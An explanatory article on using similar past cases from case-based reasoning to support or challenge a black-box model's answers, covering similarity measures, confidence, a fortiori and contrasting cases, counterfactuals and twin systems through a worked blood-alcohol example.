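# Showing similar past cases to support or challenge a black-box system's answer

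## How a past case can support or challenge a machine's answer

A black box is a system that returns an answer without a usable account of how it got there, as many neural networks do. When a bank's model rejects a loan application or a hospital's model flags a scan as suspicious, the person who has to act on the answer cannot follow the computation behind it. One way to help is to search past cases with known outcomes for one that closely resembles the present case. The person then has some reason to accept the machine's answer if the past outcome agrees with it, and a reason to look again if it doesn't.

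The idea comes from case-based reasoning (CBR), a branch of artificial intelligence that solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing its solution. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, trace it to Roger Schank's work on how people are reminded of earlier situations, and to CYRUS, a program Janet Kolodner built at Yale to answer questions about the travels and meetings of US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. They give the example of a physician whose patient reminds him of someone he treated two weeks earlier. If the symptoms prompted the reminder, he can reuse the earlier diagnosis. Aamodt and Plaza also count justifying or criticising someone else's proposed solution as problem solving, and here the proposed solution comes from a machine.

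### Why an accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose a black box is right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, about 100 are wrong, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which ones. Gates, Kisby and Leake (2019) start from this problem in *CBR Confidence as a Basis for Confidence in Black Box Systems*, noting that a global measure assigns the same confidence to every answer, so it cannot help anyone choose which answers to verify or reject. This matters most when checking an answer takes a long time. An expert who has time to check only 50 of the 1,000 answers, and picks them at random, would find about five of the 100 errors.

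*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) is a recent attempt to address this difficulty for language models that outside users can reach only through a text interface. The usual method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, but each repetition adds to the cost. The paper's method instead measures how the model's written reasoning converges towards the candidate answers. Both methods rely on what the model itself has written, whereas a store of past cases adds a different kind of evidence by recording how similar problems actually turned out.

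### Cases and similarity

A *case* is a past problem stored with its known solution, and a *case base* is a collection of cases. The solution may be a class, such as "over the limit", or a number, such as a price. The *query* is the new problem that the black box has answered. Retrieving means comparing the query with the stored cases and returning the closest one, called the query's *nearest neighbour*.

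"Closest" needs a measure. The simplest describes each problem by a list of features and adds up the differences. In the version that Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers*, give, every numeric feature is first rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so that a feature with large numbers does not swamp the others. The difference on a numeric feature is then the gap between the two values. On a feature with separate categories, the difference is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Each feature has a weight for its importance, and the distance is the weighted sum of the differences. Dividing that sum by the total weight and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity that runs from 0 to 1. For numeric features:

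$$\text{sim}(q,x) = 1 - \frac{\sum_f w_f \,\dfrac{|q_f - x_f|}{r_f}}{\sum_f w_f}$$

Here $q_f$ and $x_f$ are the values of feature $f$ in the query and in the stored case, $w_f$ is the feature's weight, and $r_f$ is its range (the largest possible value minus the smallest).

To illustrate the measure, suppose a black box judges whether people leaving a pub are over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Its two input features are the number of units of alcohol each person drank, which varies over a range of 10, and the number of hours they spent drinking, which varies over a range of 5. Both features carry equal weight. The case base holds three earlier drinkers who had blood tests.

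| Case | Units | Hours | Known outcome | Similarity to Query 1 (6 units, 3 hours) | Similarity to Query 2 (4 units, 3.25 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 3 | over | 0.975 | 0.85 |
| B | 5 | 3 | over | 0.95 | 0.925 |
| C | 4 | 3.5 | under | 0.85 | 0.975 |

Query 1 is a drinker who had 6 units in 3 hours, and the black box answers "over". The query differs from case A by 0.5 units out of 10, or 0.05, and the hours are the same. The average difference is 0.025, which gives a similarity of 0.975. Case B has a similarity of 0.95 and case C 0.85, so A is the nearest neighbour. A is a *supporting case* because it was also over the limit, which agrees with the black box's answer.

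For Query 2, a drinker who had 4 units in 3.25 hours, the black box again predicts "over". The nearest neighbour is C, which has the same number of units and differs by a quarter of an hour. C was under the limit, so it is a *conflicting case*. The nearest case that was over the limit is B, at 0.925.

The black box may still be right about Query 2. Two of the three stored drinkers were over the limit, so a majority vote among them supports its answer. Cunningham and Delany also describe a vote in which each neighbour counts for 1 divided by its distance from the query. By that rule C has 40 votes (1 divided by 0.025) against 20 for A and B together, and the result changes to "under". But the drinker in Query 2 took the same amount of alcohol as C in slightly less time, which left the body less time to break it down, so if anything this drinker's level should be a little higher than C's. The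 distance formula counts the quarter-hour difference as small and ignores its direction, which a person comparing the two cases can notice.

### The premise behind the comparison

Showing similar past cases is worthwhile only if similar problems tend to have similar outcomes. Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, states that case-based reasoning rests on two tenets about the world. The first is that similar problems have similar solutions. The second is that the types of problem a reasoner meets tend to recur, so a memory of old ones will be useful. Anthony and Ratsaby, in *A probabilistic approach to case-based inference*, call the first tenet a hypothesis. That word fits, because the tenet can fail in some domains, and for some problems in a domain where it mostly holds.

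The assumption that similar problems have similar solutions fails most obviously close to a *decision boundary*, the line in the space of problems where the correct solution changes. (A system's predictions also have a boundary, which may be in a different place.) In the example, the decision boundary lies somewhere between B and C, and two drinkers on either side of it may differ by only half a glass of wine but have different outcomes.

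The premise also depends on which features the case base records. Leake claims that similar problems will have similar solutions given the right way of describing the problems. The invented case base records nothing about body size or food. If two drinkers each had 5 units in 3 hours, the formula above gives them a similarity of exactly 1, even if one is slight and has not eaten and the other is heavy and well fed. A breathalyser may well give them different readings. The real data behind many studies in this field are richer. The blood-alcohol cases used in *Cases are King*, by Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, came from 85 people leaving a pub and recorded gender, frame size and whether the person had eaten, as well as the amount drunk and the length of the visit.

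A similarity of 0.975 depends on the chosen features and weights, and does not mean there is a 97.5 per cent chance that the two outcomes match. In the example, the weights make no difference to the nearest neighbour, because A is at least as close to Query 1 as B and C are on both features, and C is at least as close to Query 2 as A and B are. If a query were near one case in units and near another in hours, its nearest neighbour would depend on the weights, and a designer who changed them could replace a supporting case with a conflicting one.

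### Confidence and trust

*Confidence* and *trust*, which everyday speech uses interchangeably, have separate meanings in this literature. Confidence is the degree of belief that a particular answer is correct, which a system computes and expresses as a number between 0 and 1. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the system. Gates and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction, treating confidence as a technical property of a system and trust as a psychological property of the person using it. A person's trust may not match the system's confidence. For example, a driver may refuse to believe a reading with a confidence of 0.95, or a tired clerk may accept one with a confidence of 0.4.

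Well before the 2019 paper, researchers had devised ways for nearest-neighbour and case-based systems to compute confidence in their own solutions. Dasarathy (1995), in *Nearest unlike neighbor (NUN)*, based such a measure on the *nearest unlike neighbour*, the most similar case whose solution differs from the answer being examined. (For both queries in the example, that case is C.) Comparing the measure with a threshold set by the user determines whether the decision is acceptable. Cheetham (2000), in *Case-Based Reasoning with Confidence*, used a statistical method to turn information from the reasoning process into a confidence value, so that users would know when to use a result.

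An explanation of a model's answer may not explain its confidence score, a number between 0 and 1. Explanations based on logic pick out a set of input features sufficient to guarantee the predicted class. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) shows that the model's confidence can still drop when those features stay fixed. The paper therefore adds a guaranteed minimum confidence to the explanation, which usually makes the explanation longer. The 2019 proposal also aims to explain confidence, but it uses cases instead of logic.

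### Showing the case when confidence is low

Gates and colleagues' system, COBB ("Case-based cOnfidence for Black Box"), is a kind of *twin system*, which pairs a black box with a case-based reasoner. Both have access to the same training data, and each works out its own solution to the query. The black box's solution is the one used, and the case-based reasoner's solution serves as a second opinion. COBB computes how much confidence the black box's answer deserves from the distance between the two solutions and a few other measures.

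The case-based system is probably the less accurate of the two, since otherwise, as Gates and colleagues point out, it ought to be doing the main job itself. They argue that its independence still has value, and that an answer at odds with the outcomes of similar problems deserves less confidence if similar problems mostly have similar outcomes. In an invented example, a black box is right 90 per cent of the time and a case-based system 80 per cent, on a question with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. The two will disagree on 26 per cent of queries. The black box is still right in about 69 per cent of these disagreements, but they contain four fifths of all its errors. When the two agree, the black box is right about 97 per cent of the time. Real pairs of systems will do less well, since two systems that learn from the same data are likely to share some mistakes.

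Under the proposal, COBB can show the user the case it has retrieved when low confidence suggests that an answer needs more scrutiny. If the case's solution agrees with the black box's answer, the case supports that answer. If it disagrees, the user can examine the conflict. COBB could also show *bracketing cases*, which are the most similar case with the same solution as the answer and the most similar case with a different one. Gates and colleagues credit this pairing to a design aid for sheet-metal car parts, which Leake, Birnbaum and colleagues (2001) presented in *An Integrated Interface for Proactive, Experience-Based Design Support*. The user could also see the figures behind the confidence value, such as how many of the closest cases share the same solution.

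For Query 1, a low score would lead the system to show case A to substantiate the answer, and the bracketing pair would be A and C. The user would see that one drinker was over the limit after 6.5 units in 3 hours, that another was under it after 4 units in 3.5 hours, and that the current drinker's 6 units are much closer to the first drinker's total. For Query 2, the user would see C as a conflicting case, or C and B as the bracketing pair, and would have to decide whether someone who drank 4 units in 3.25 hours is more like the drinker who had 4 units or the one who had 5.

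Lawyers also argue from past cases. Leake (1996) gives the example of a tax lawyer who argues for a home-office deduction by citing earlier cases in which the deduction was granted. The lawyer must also show that those cases are more relevant than the ones in which it was refused. Citing a single precedent omits this comparison. *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026) similarly claims that in advisory systems, similar cases show users what to focus on and which outcomes might arise, and let them argue the pros and cons of interpreting a situation in a certain way.

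Gates and colleagues regard showing cases only when confidence is low as the key added benefit. If a similar case appeared next to every answer, a user with 1,000 answers to read would also have 1,000 cases to read. Their scheme directs the user's attention only to problems that are likely to deserve it. An earlier design also tied the display to confidence. According to Gates and Leake, in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, an explanation component that Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle described in 2005 always gave the user a retrieved case and a confidence value, and added a counter-case when the value fell below a threshold.

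Under this restriction, a wrong answer with a high score reaches the user with no case attached. The display can therefore be no better than the score that triggers it, which the 2019 paper tested on four data sets. Substantiation also has a drawback at low confidence, because the retrieved case may agree with the black box even though the score is low. This may happen because even the closest case is not very close, or because other near cases support a different answer. The user then sees a reassuring example when the low score is a reason for caution. A bracketing pair reduces this problem by also showing the opposing case.

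Gates and colleagues did not test the display on users, so their 2019 paper does not show whether people would check the right answers or be reassured when they shouldn't be. Their experiment measured how well the confidence scores ranked the black box's answers by error, and they named the value of explanations aimed at confidence as a topic for future work.

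## Methods for choosing which cases to show

In the drinking example, Case A is the nearest neighbour of Query 1, but the less similar Case B supports the black box's answer better. The drinker in Query 1 had 6 units in 3 hours. The drinker in Case A had 6.5 units in the same time and was over the limit, which is rather weak support because anyone who doubts the answer can reply that this person simply drank more. The drinker in Case B was also over the limit after only 5 units in 3 hours, so 6 units should be enough too.

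An *a fortiori* case (Latin for "from the stronger") has the same solution as the system's answer, but its features point to that solution less strongly than the query's do. Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004) observed in *Explanation oriented retrieval* that such cases lie between the query and the decision boundary, and that they can be more convincing than the nearest neighbour. Their examples came from two medical decision-support tasks. If a system judges that a patient with a moderate temperature can go home, a past patient who went home with a much higher temperature is a better precedent than one whose temperature was the same.

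The argument assumes that increasing the feature always moves the outcome in the same direction, as drinking more alcohol raises blood-alcohol level. It also assumes that the query and the case are alike in whatever the case base leaves out, such as body size.

### Scoring cases by how well they explain

Doyle and colleagues' method, explanation-oriented retrieval, starts once the system has an answer. It gathers a set of the query's nearest neighbours and ranks them again with a second measure, *explanation utility*. A case whose class differs from the answer gets a utility of zero. Every other case gets a weighted average of scores for its individual features:

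$$\text{util}(x,q,c) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the class of } x \text{ is not } c \\[4pt] \dfrac{\sum_f w_f\,u_f(x_f,q_f,c)}{\sum_f w_f} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the answer and $w_f$ is the weight of feature $f$, as in the similarity formula. The new term, $u_f$, is a curve that a domain expert draws for each feature and class. For units of alcohol and the answer "over", the curve is high when the stored drinker drank less than the query drinker, though it falls gently as the gap between them grows, and it is low when the stored drinker drank more. For the answer "under", the curve is higher for people who drank more.

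Suppose an expert's curve for units gives A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 0.9 against Query 1, and both score 0.8 on hours. With equal weights, A's utility is 0.6 and B's is 0.85. C's utility is zero because C was under the limit. The system therefore shows B.

In *KLEOR* (Cummins and Bridge, 2006), an expert preferred the method's choice to the nearest neighbour for eight out of nine queries. The exception was a query whose nearest neighbour was identical to it.

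The disadvantage is that the curves are laborious to draw. A case base with 14 features and two classes needs up to 28 of them, and the right shape depends on the domain. In a system for treating bronchiolitis, a chest infection in infants, the experts wanted the curve for a child's age to fall more steeply than the one for alcohol. *"Even if" Explanations* (Aryal and Keane, 2023), a survey of this literature, notes that the utilities in one user test had to be redefined halfway through to match what people found convincing. The curves assume which differences make a case persuasive, which is what the researchers were trying to find out.

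### Using the opposite outcome to find the boundary

Cummins and Bridge's method, KLEOR (short for "knowledge lite explanation oriented retrieval"), uses only the ordinary similarity measure to look for a case near the class boundary. It first finds the query's nearest unlike neighbour, which is the most similar case from a different class. It then looks for a case in the query's class that is close to that neighbour. The boundary must lie between the neighbour and the query, so such a case should also be close to the boundary.

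KLEOR has three variants, all of which require the case shown to have the same class as the answer. In the conditions below, $q$ is the query, $u$ is the nearest unlike neighbour and $x$ is the case to show.

- **Sim-Miss** chooses the $x$ that is most similar to $u$.
- **Global-Sim** does the same, but considers only cases for which $\text{sim}(q,x) > \text{sim}(q,u)$.
- **Attr-Sim** compares the features one at a time. It chooses the $x$ with the most features on which $x$ is closer to $q$ than $u$ is, and breaks ties by similarity to $u$.

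For Query 1, $u$ is C. B and C differ by 1 unit out of 10 and half an hour out of 5, which gives a similarity of 0.9. A and C differ by 2.5 units and half an hour, which gives a similarity of 0.825. Sim-Miss therefore chooses B, which was also the better case according to the expert's curves. The other two variants also choose B.

Sim-Miss can choose a poor precedent when a class occupies two separate regions. Suppose a system classes a temperature of 39.5°C as abnormal. The only normal case on file is 36.5°C, and the abnormal cases are a feverish patient at 38.5°C and a hypothermic one at 35°C. Sim-Miss would choose the hypothermic patient as the precedent for the fever, because 35°C is closer to the normal reading than 38.5°C is. Global-Sim excludes that patient because 35°C is further from the query than the normal case is.

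Attr-Sim addresses a different problem, where one or two very similar features outweigh others that differ in the wrong direction. Cummins and Bridge say it requires each numeric value to lie between the query's and the unlike neighbour's, but the inequality as written compares only distances, not direction. A therefore satisfies it for units drunk, despite having a higher value than the query, and only the tie-break in favour of B keeps A from being chosen.

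An odd case that sits among neighbours of the other class may be the nearest unlike neighbour without being across the boundary. Cummins and Bridge therefore also require $u$ to be less similar to the nearest same-class case than the query is. C meets this condition for Query 1, because its similarity to A is 0.825 and the query's is 0.975.

In Query 2, the answer has no good precedent. The black box again predicts "over", this time for 4 units in 3.25 hours. Sim-Miss returns B, who drank more in less time, so B's result does not support the answer. Global-Sim and Attr-Sim both reject B. But in the published system, a variant that finds no suitable case falls back on the nearest same-class case, which is B again. The user would then see the same weak precedent, with no sign that the search had failed. It would be more useful to report that nobody on file was over the limit after drinking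 so little.

### How the methods compared

Cummins and Bridge tested the methods on data collected from 127 people in Dublin pubs on one evening in February 2005. Each record held the person's weight and gender, the units of alcohol drunk, the time spent drinking, the size of the last meal and a breathalyser result. They split the data into 85 stored cases and 42 queries 100 times, each time predicting every query's class from its three nearest neighbours.

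In the second part of the test, 30 staff and students from their department each made six comparisons. Every comparison showed a query, its correctly predicted class and two different cases, each chosen by a different method. Participants picked the case that better convinced them of the prediction.

| Method | Queries on which it fell back on the nearest same-class case | Times people preferred its case, out of 90 |
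|---|---|---|
| Explanation-oriented retrieval | 5% | 14 |
| Sim-Miss | 20% | 61 |
| Global-Sim | 41% | 36 |
| Attr-Sim | 24% | 57 |

In direct comparisons, Sim-Miss beat explanation-oriented retrieval 27 to 2, with one tie. Sim-Miss and Attr-Sim each won 14 times against the other. Cummins and Bridge were surprised that the expert curves did so poorly, and conceded that their curves may have been wrong for this domain. If so, the experiment tested one set of curves rather than the method, although the result also confirms how hard the curves are to get right. Sixteen of the 30 participants had already heard the idea behind the experiment, but their preferences were much like those of the other 14.

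KLEOR's stated purpose is to convince the user that the prediction is correct, and every prediction in the comparison was correct. When a prediction is wrong, KLEOR still searches for the most persuasive case in its favour. A fortiori cases are in effect "even if" arguments, and Aryal and Keane's survey cites psychological evidence that such arguments discourage people from questioning an outcome. A designer who wants users to catch errors cannot choose cases by persuasiveness alone.

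Cummins and Bridge point out that cases with a faulty measurement or a wrong label also tend to lie near the boundary of their class, where KLEOR selects precedents. If the laboratory had mixed up B's blood sample, B would still be the precedent for Query 1, and probably for many other drinkers too. One remedy they propose is to replace KLEOR's last condition with a milder one, such as choosing the eligible case closest to the query.

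### Four displays compared

The possible displays answer different questions, and the two queries show how far their results can diverge.

| Display | Question it answers | Query 1 (6 units, 3 hours) | Query 2 (4 units, 3.25 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | How did the most similar past problem turn out? | A, over | C, under |
| A fortiori case | Did a problem with weaker grounds for this answer still have this outcome? | B, over | None |
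| Nearest unlike neighbour | What is the most similar problem that turned out differently? | C, under | C, under |
| Bracketing pair | What is the closest case on each side? | A, over, and C, under | B, over, and C, under |

Of the four, only the nearest neighbour can either agree or disagree with the system's answer. An a fortiori case always agrees and a nearest unlike neighbour always disagrees, so a user learns nothing from their solutions alone. The user has to judge how close these cases are to the query, or notice that one is missing. For example, C is the nearest unlike neighbour for both queries, but it is much closer to Query 2.

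A bracketing pair shows that the outcome changes at least once between two known points. With A and C, the change comes somewhere between 6.5 units in 3 hours and 4 units in 3.5 hours, and Query 1 falls within that range. B and C would be a better pair for Query 1 because they narrow the range to between 5 and 4 units, and the drinker is then clearly beyond it. Query 2 is already paired with B and C, but its outcome remains in doubt because the drinker falls between them.

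A pair also does not identify which feature makes the difference. B drank both more and faster than C, so a reader cannot separate the two effects by comparing their blood tests. The word "bracketing" can also mislead, because the definition does not require the two cases to lie on opposite sides of the query. For someone who had 7 units in 3 hours, the pair would again be A and C, both of whom drank less.

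Showing both sides is most useful when the evidence is evenly balanced. Cummins and Bridge describe a case with two "over" neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.4, and one "under" neighbour with a similarity of 0.75. If votes are weighted by similarity, "over" wins by 0.8 to 0.75. They consider it misleading, and in some domains dangerous, to show only a supporting case, because this hides how close the vote was. They suggest retrieving a case for each competing outcome.

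### Shared features that count against the answer

Any matching feature raises the similarity score between the query and a stored case, whether or not that feature favours the outcome. McSherry (2004), in *Explaining the Pros and Cons of Conclusions in CBR*, argued that precedents can mislead for this reason. Suppose the records also covered meals, and both A and the drinker in Query 1 had eaten a full dinner. A user might take this match as part of the reason for the answer "over", although food slows the absorption of alcohol and makes that answer less likely. The precedent remains relevant because A was over the limit despite the dinner, but the user needs to know that the dinner is evidence against that answer.

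McSherry instead works out which of the query's features support the predicted outcome and which oppose it. For a numeric feature, his method chooses a threshold between supporting and opposing values based on how much evidence the values on each side provide. Suppose 30 of 40 drinkers over the limit had more than 5 units, compared with 10 of 40 drinkers under it. Having more than 5 units then supports "over" because it is three times as common among drinkers over the limit, while having 5 or fewer opposes "over" because it is three times as common among those under it.

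The same difficulty affects a fortiori cases with several features. Cummins and Bridge describe a precedent for "over" in which the person weighed more and drank less than the person in the query, which strengthens the argument, but had eaten a smaller meal, which weakens it. This will happen more often when cases have more features. They noticed informally that an expert struggled to judge cases with 14 features. Leaving out the less important ones would make the comparison easier, but users may suspect that the system is hiding something.

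### Many classes and numerical answers

The drinking example has two classes, so a case that disagrees with "over" can only be "under". With ten possible diagnoses, the nearest unlike neighbour may have any of the other nine. It may well have a harmless condition that nobody would confuse with the predicted one, while a case of the dangerous alternative that worries the doctor is slightly further away. KLEOR can be run separately against each alternative class without taking more expert time, whereas explanation-oriented retrieval would need a new set of curves for every class. But nine comparisons are too many to show at once, and Cummins and Bridge leave open how to present them. One option is to let the doctor name the alternative to compare.

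When the answer is a number, two solutions will rarely be identical, so the designer has to decide how close they must be to count as the same. Suppose a black box values a house at £300,000 and the most similar house sold for £312,000. The sale supports the valuation if the tolerance is 5 per cent (£15,000), but conflicts with it if the tolerance is 3 per cent (£9,000). The tolerance also determines which case is the nearest unlike neighbour. A display that labels cases as agreeing or conflicting needs a tolerance, but a confidence score such as the one Gates and colleagues proposed can use the distance between the two solutions directly.

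A designer could instead show the most similar house that sold for more than the valuation and the most similar one that sold for less. This needs no tolerance, but the valuation will always fall between the two prices, even when it is badly wrong, so the user would have to look at the size of each gap. If the houses sold for £302,000 and £180,000, the pair offers some support for the valuation when the £180,000 house is a much poorer match, and a reason for doubt when the £302,000 house is the poorer match.

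### When the case base has no good contrast

All these methods assume that a suitable case exists. In *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, Keane and Smyth (2020) checked how often suitable contrasting cases exist. A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change that would have altered the outcome, and a nearest unlike neighbour can serve as one if it differs from the query in few enough ways. Keane and Smyth called a counterfactual good if it differs on no more than two features, a limit they based on research into how people learn categories. They acknowledged that the limit needed more testing with users.

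In one example, an 80 kg man drank 6 units in an hour on an empty stomach and was over the limit. A good contrasting case is a man who differs only in having taken an hour and a half, and who was under the limit. A bad one is a woman of the same weight who drank 6.5 units over three hours with a full meal. She was also under the limit, but she differs from the first man in four ways, so the reader cannot tell which differences mattered.

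Keane and Smyth compared pairs of cases from different classes in 20 data sets that researchers in this field commonly use. The share of pairs that differed on only one feature rounded to zero in all 20. Pairs that differed on two features reached 1.5 per cent in a blood-alcohol data set and 0.3 per cent in two others, and rounded to zero in the rest. In most of the data sets, over 99 per cent of the pairs were in the category with the most differences.

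These figures overstate the shortage in two ways. The count required exact matches, so 80 kg and 80.1 kg counted as different weights. It also measured the share of pairs, whereas a user needs only one good contrast for the case at hand. In the blood-alcohol data, 1.5 per cent of 19 million pairs is 285,000 pairs among 9,291 cases. Good contrasts are still scarce by a more useful measure, the share of cases that have at least one. That share averaged about 11 per cent across five data sets, with a tolerance of 1 to 2 per cent for matching feature values.

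Their remedy is to construct the missing contrast from a pair that already exists. Suppose the query is a man of 78 kg who had 6.2 units in an hour on an empty stomach, and the black box says "over". The method takes these steps:

1. It finds the good pair whose first member is most similar to the query. Here that is the pair of 80 kg men, who differ only in their drinking time.
2. It copies the query's own values for the features on which the pair match, and takes the remaining value from the pair's second member. The result is an imaginary man of 78 kg who had 6.2 units in an hour and a half on an empty stomach.
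3. It asks the black box to classify this imaginary man. If the answer is "under", he becomes the contrast.
4. If the answer is still "over", it tries the drinking times of real people who were under the limit, starting with those most similar to the query, until the answer changes or it runs out of people.

The first three steps raised the share of cases with a good contrast from about 11 per cent to just over 40 per cent, and the fourth raised it to just under 94 per cent. On a set of 6,400 wines, the share rose from 6 per cent to almost 90 per cent. When both stages produced a contrast and the method kept the closer one, the constructed cases were on average closer to their queries than the naturally occurring good contrasts were to theirs.

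The imaginary man never took a blood test, so his outcome is whatever the black box predicts. Comparing him with the real case can show where the black box's answer changes, but it gives no independent evidence about whether that answer is right. If the black box is wrong about everyone who drinks quickly, it will be wrong about him too. A constructed contrast can therefore help explain the black box's behaviour, but challenging its answer requires a stored case with a known outcome.

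### Newer methods for "even if" cases

Recent work treats a fortiori cases as a form of *semi-factual*, an explanation that describes a change that would not have altered the outcome, such as "even if you had drunk only 5 units, you would still be over the limit". *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) reports that semi-factuals still have no generally accepted formal definition, because the aim of changing the inputs as much as possible conflicts with the aim of changing as few of them as possible.

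Aryal and Keane's survey compared five ways of choosing semi-factuals from stored cases on seven data sets. Three were the KLEOR variants. The fourth, from *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham, 2009), fits a simple statistical model to the cases around the query and picks the same-class neighbour that is most marginal according to the model. The model can learn from the data that more alcohol makes "over" more likely, so no expert has to specify the direction of the effect. The fifth, the survey's own Most Distant Neighbour method, looks for a same-class case that matches the query on many features but is as far from it as possible on one.

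Most Distant Neighbour ranked first on three of the six measures. All three gave higher scores to cases farther from the query, and one was the method's own scoring formula. It did poorly on the number of features that differed from the query. On three data sets, every case it chose differed on more than two. The survey recommended this method and the local statistical model as baselines for future work.

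The drinking example exposes a further weakness: the method rewards distance from the query in either direction, but distance makes a case persuasive only if it is towards the boundary. The method scores distance separately for cases above and below the query, so A (the only "over" case with more units than Query 1) and B (the only one with fewer) each get the full score for distance. Both also match the query on hours, so they tie. Yet the explanation based on A, "even if you had drunk more, you would still be over", does not explain why the query is over.

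Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, address a different gap: a semi-factual doesn't explain why the outcome stays the same. In their example, a bank has accepted Mark's application for $20,000, and he learns that it would have accepted one for $65,000. The more informative version adds that his fair credit score makes this possible.

Their method generates candidates that change one key feature as much as possible and the others as little as possible, while keeping the predicted class the same and the values plausible. It then moves from the query to each candidate in small steps, calculating how much each feature contributes to the prediction at every step. As the loan grows, it contributes less to acceptance and the credit score contributes more, even though the score stays at 550. The method selects the candidate for which the key feature's contribution falls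 most consistently, and identifies the feature whose contribution rises most consistently as the hidden reason.

Aryal and Keane found this seesaw pattern in 89 per cent of roughly 10,000 high-quality semi-factuals from earlier methods. Their own method selects for the pattern and, as expected, produced it for almost all queries in four of five data sets. In a more demanding test, they compared their method's semi-factuals with the best from eight earlier methods. On all five data sets, theirs changed fewer features and lay more securely within the predicted class. In a study with 15 participants, the participants usually chose the version that named the hidden reason.

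Naming that reason partly answers McSherry's objection, because it separates the feature that keeps the outcome the same from the one that counts against it. The semi-factuals are generated, so, like the imaginary drinker, they have no actual outcome. The step-by-step calculation could in principle run from a query to a stored case such as B, which would combine a stated reason with a real blood test, but Aryal and Keane did not test that combination.

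## What a similar case can establish about a black box

Suppose the black box in the drinking example ignores how much anyone drank and has learned a single rule, to answer "over" for anyone who drank for less than 3.4 hours. The rule fits all three stored drinkers, because A and B drank for 3 hours and were over the limit, while C drank for 3.5 hours and was under it. It also gives "over" for both queries.

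For Query 1 (6 units in 3 hours), an a fortiori display would still show B, who was over the limit after 5 units in the same time. B's blood test is a good reason to believe the answer is right. But a user who sees B will probably wrongly assume that the black box answered "over" because 6 units is a lot.

Gates and Leake use *justification* for showing that an answer is good and *transparency* for showing how the system reached it. The distinction goes back to a 2005 review by Sørmo, Cassens and Aamodt. In these terms, B helps justify the answer but does not provide transparency.

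A similar case can also explain an answer without giving any reason to believe it. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) describes a network that classifies a handwritten 6 as a 0. The training images it represents most similarly also look like 6s but are labeled 0, which explains the mistake. Anyone can see that these labels are wrong, but a user can't check a stored blood test or diagnosis by looking at it.

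### Matching cases by what matters to the black box

COBB, which Gates and colleagues proposed, is an independent design because its case-based reasoner works out its own solution. A coupled design instead takes its measure of similarity from the black box, so two cases count as similar if they match on the features that most affect the black box's answer.

Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, built a coupled system for black boxes that predict a number. It takes these steps:

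1. It makes many artificial copies of the query, each with one feature changed. A numeric feature moves up or down by a controlled amount, and a category switches to another value.
2. It asks the black box for a prediction on every copy.
3. It fits a linear model to the predictions, giving more influence to copies that are closer to the query. The model approximates the black box's behaviour around the query, much as a tangent approximates a curve at one point.
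4. It takes the size of each feature's coefficient in the linear model as that feature's weight, and uses these weights to find the query's nearest neighbour among the real training cases.
5. It produces a short text that ranks the features by importance and describes how the differences between the query and the case affect the prediction.

In one example, a neural network predicts a blood-alcohol level of 26 for a man who drank 9.9 units over 200 minutes. The system retrieves the case of a man who drank 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a measured level of 21. According to the accompanying text, drinking less and taking longer both lower the level, which accounts for the gap. For another man, who drank nothing, the amount of alcohol is the only important feature because body weight and meals then make no difference. Using the same feature weights for every query would not capture this.

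If the black box considered only time, the method would give units of alcohol a weight of zero, because changing them would never change the prediction. The text would list time as the only important feature, giving the user good reason to distrust the system. But the retrieved case would be poor evidence about the drinker. A and B would both match Query 1 perfectly, but so would someone who had half a unit in 3 hours. When a coupled reasoner chooses evidence, it ignores the features that the black box ignores, so it can improve transparency but weaken justification.

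### Twin systems

COBB is a twin system in the broad sense, but not by Keane and Kenny's narrower definition. They require a neural network and a case-based reasoner to run as separate modules on the same data set. The network makes all the predictions, and the case-based reasoner only explains them, using feature weights that describe what the network has learned. COBB's case-based reasoner also proposes solutions.

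They illustrate the idea with a network that predicts house prices. The twin retrieves houses that resemble the query on the features that matter to the network's prediction, and shows that their prices are close to the predicted one. This works only if the network is reasonably accurate and the feature weights reflect how it behaves. The user also needs enough expertise to relate the retrieved houses to the query.

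One of several ways to obtain the weights is a measure called *sensitivity*, used by a group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology that built some of the earliest twins around 1999. The group set a feature to zero, recorded how much the prediction changed, and averaged the result over the training data. This gives one set of weights for all queries, whereas Nugent and Cunningham's method produces new weights for each query.

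*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) describes a method for comparing cases by their *feature contributions* in a deep network. A contribution is a unit's activity multiplied by the strength of its connection to the predicted class. The method tends to retrieve cases that the network puts in the same class as the query, for similar reasons. Agreement between the two predictions adds little evidence because it partly results from how the method selects cases. The retrieved case's true label is more informative because it may differ from the network's prediction.

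A coupled design can still help users judge whether an answer is right. In *Explaining Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis and Classification using Case-based Reasoning*, Olsson, Gillblad and colleagues derive similarity from the classifier's own probability model, then use the classifier's accuracy on the most similar cases as a measure of confidence. If the classifier was wrong about four of the ten cases most similar to the query, there is some reason to doubt its answer. This works best with cases that the classifier was not trained on, since most classifiers are more accurate on their training data.

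Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and read 90 papers in full. They found 34 papers on true twins, covering 21 distinct systems. Fewer than five of the papers they examined had adequately tested with users whether cases made a model easier to interpret. But Kenny and colleagues have since run user studies of a twin system.

### A twin that can disagree

Most twins look for cases that explain the network's answer. *A Twin XCBR System Using Supportive and Contrastive Explanations* (Bayrak and Bach, 2023) describes one, built at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), that can also return a conflicting case. It grew out of work on when to explain. Their earlier system, presented in *When to Explain?*, gives an explanation only if the query resembles stored cases that have a case of the opposite class nearby. In a test with 1,000 artificial cases, 502 had such a neighbour,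 so this condition was not very selective.

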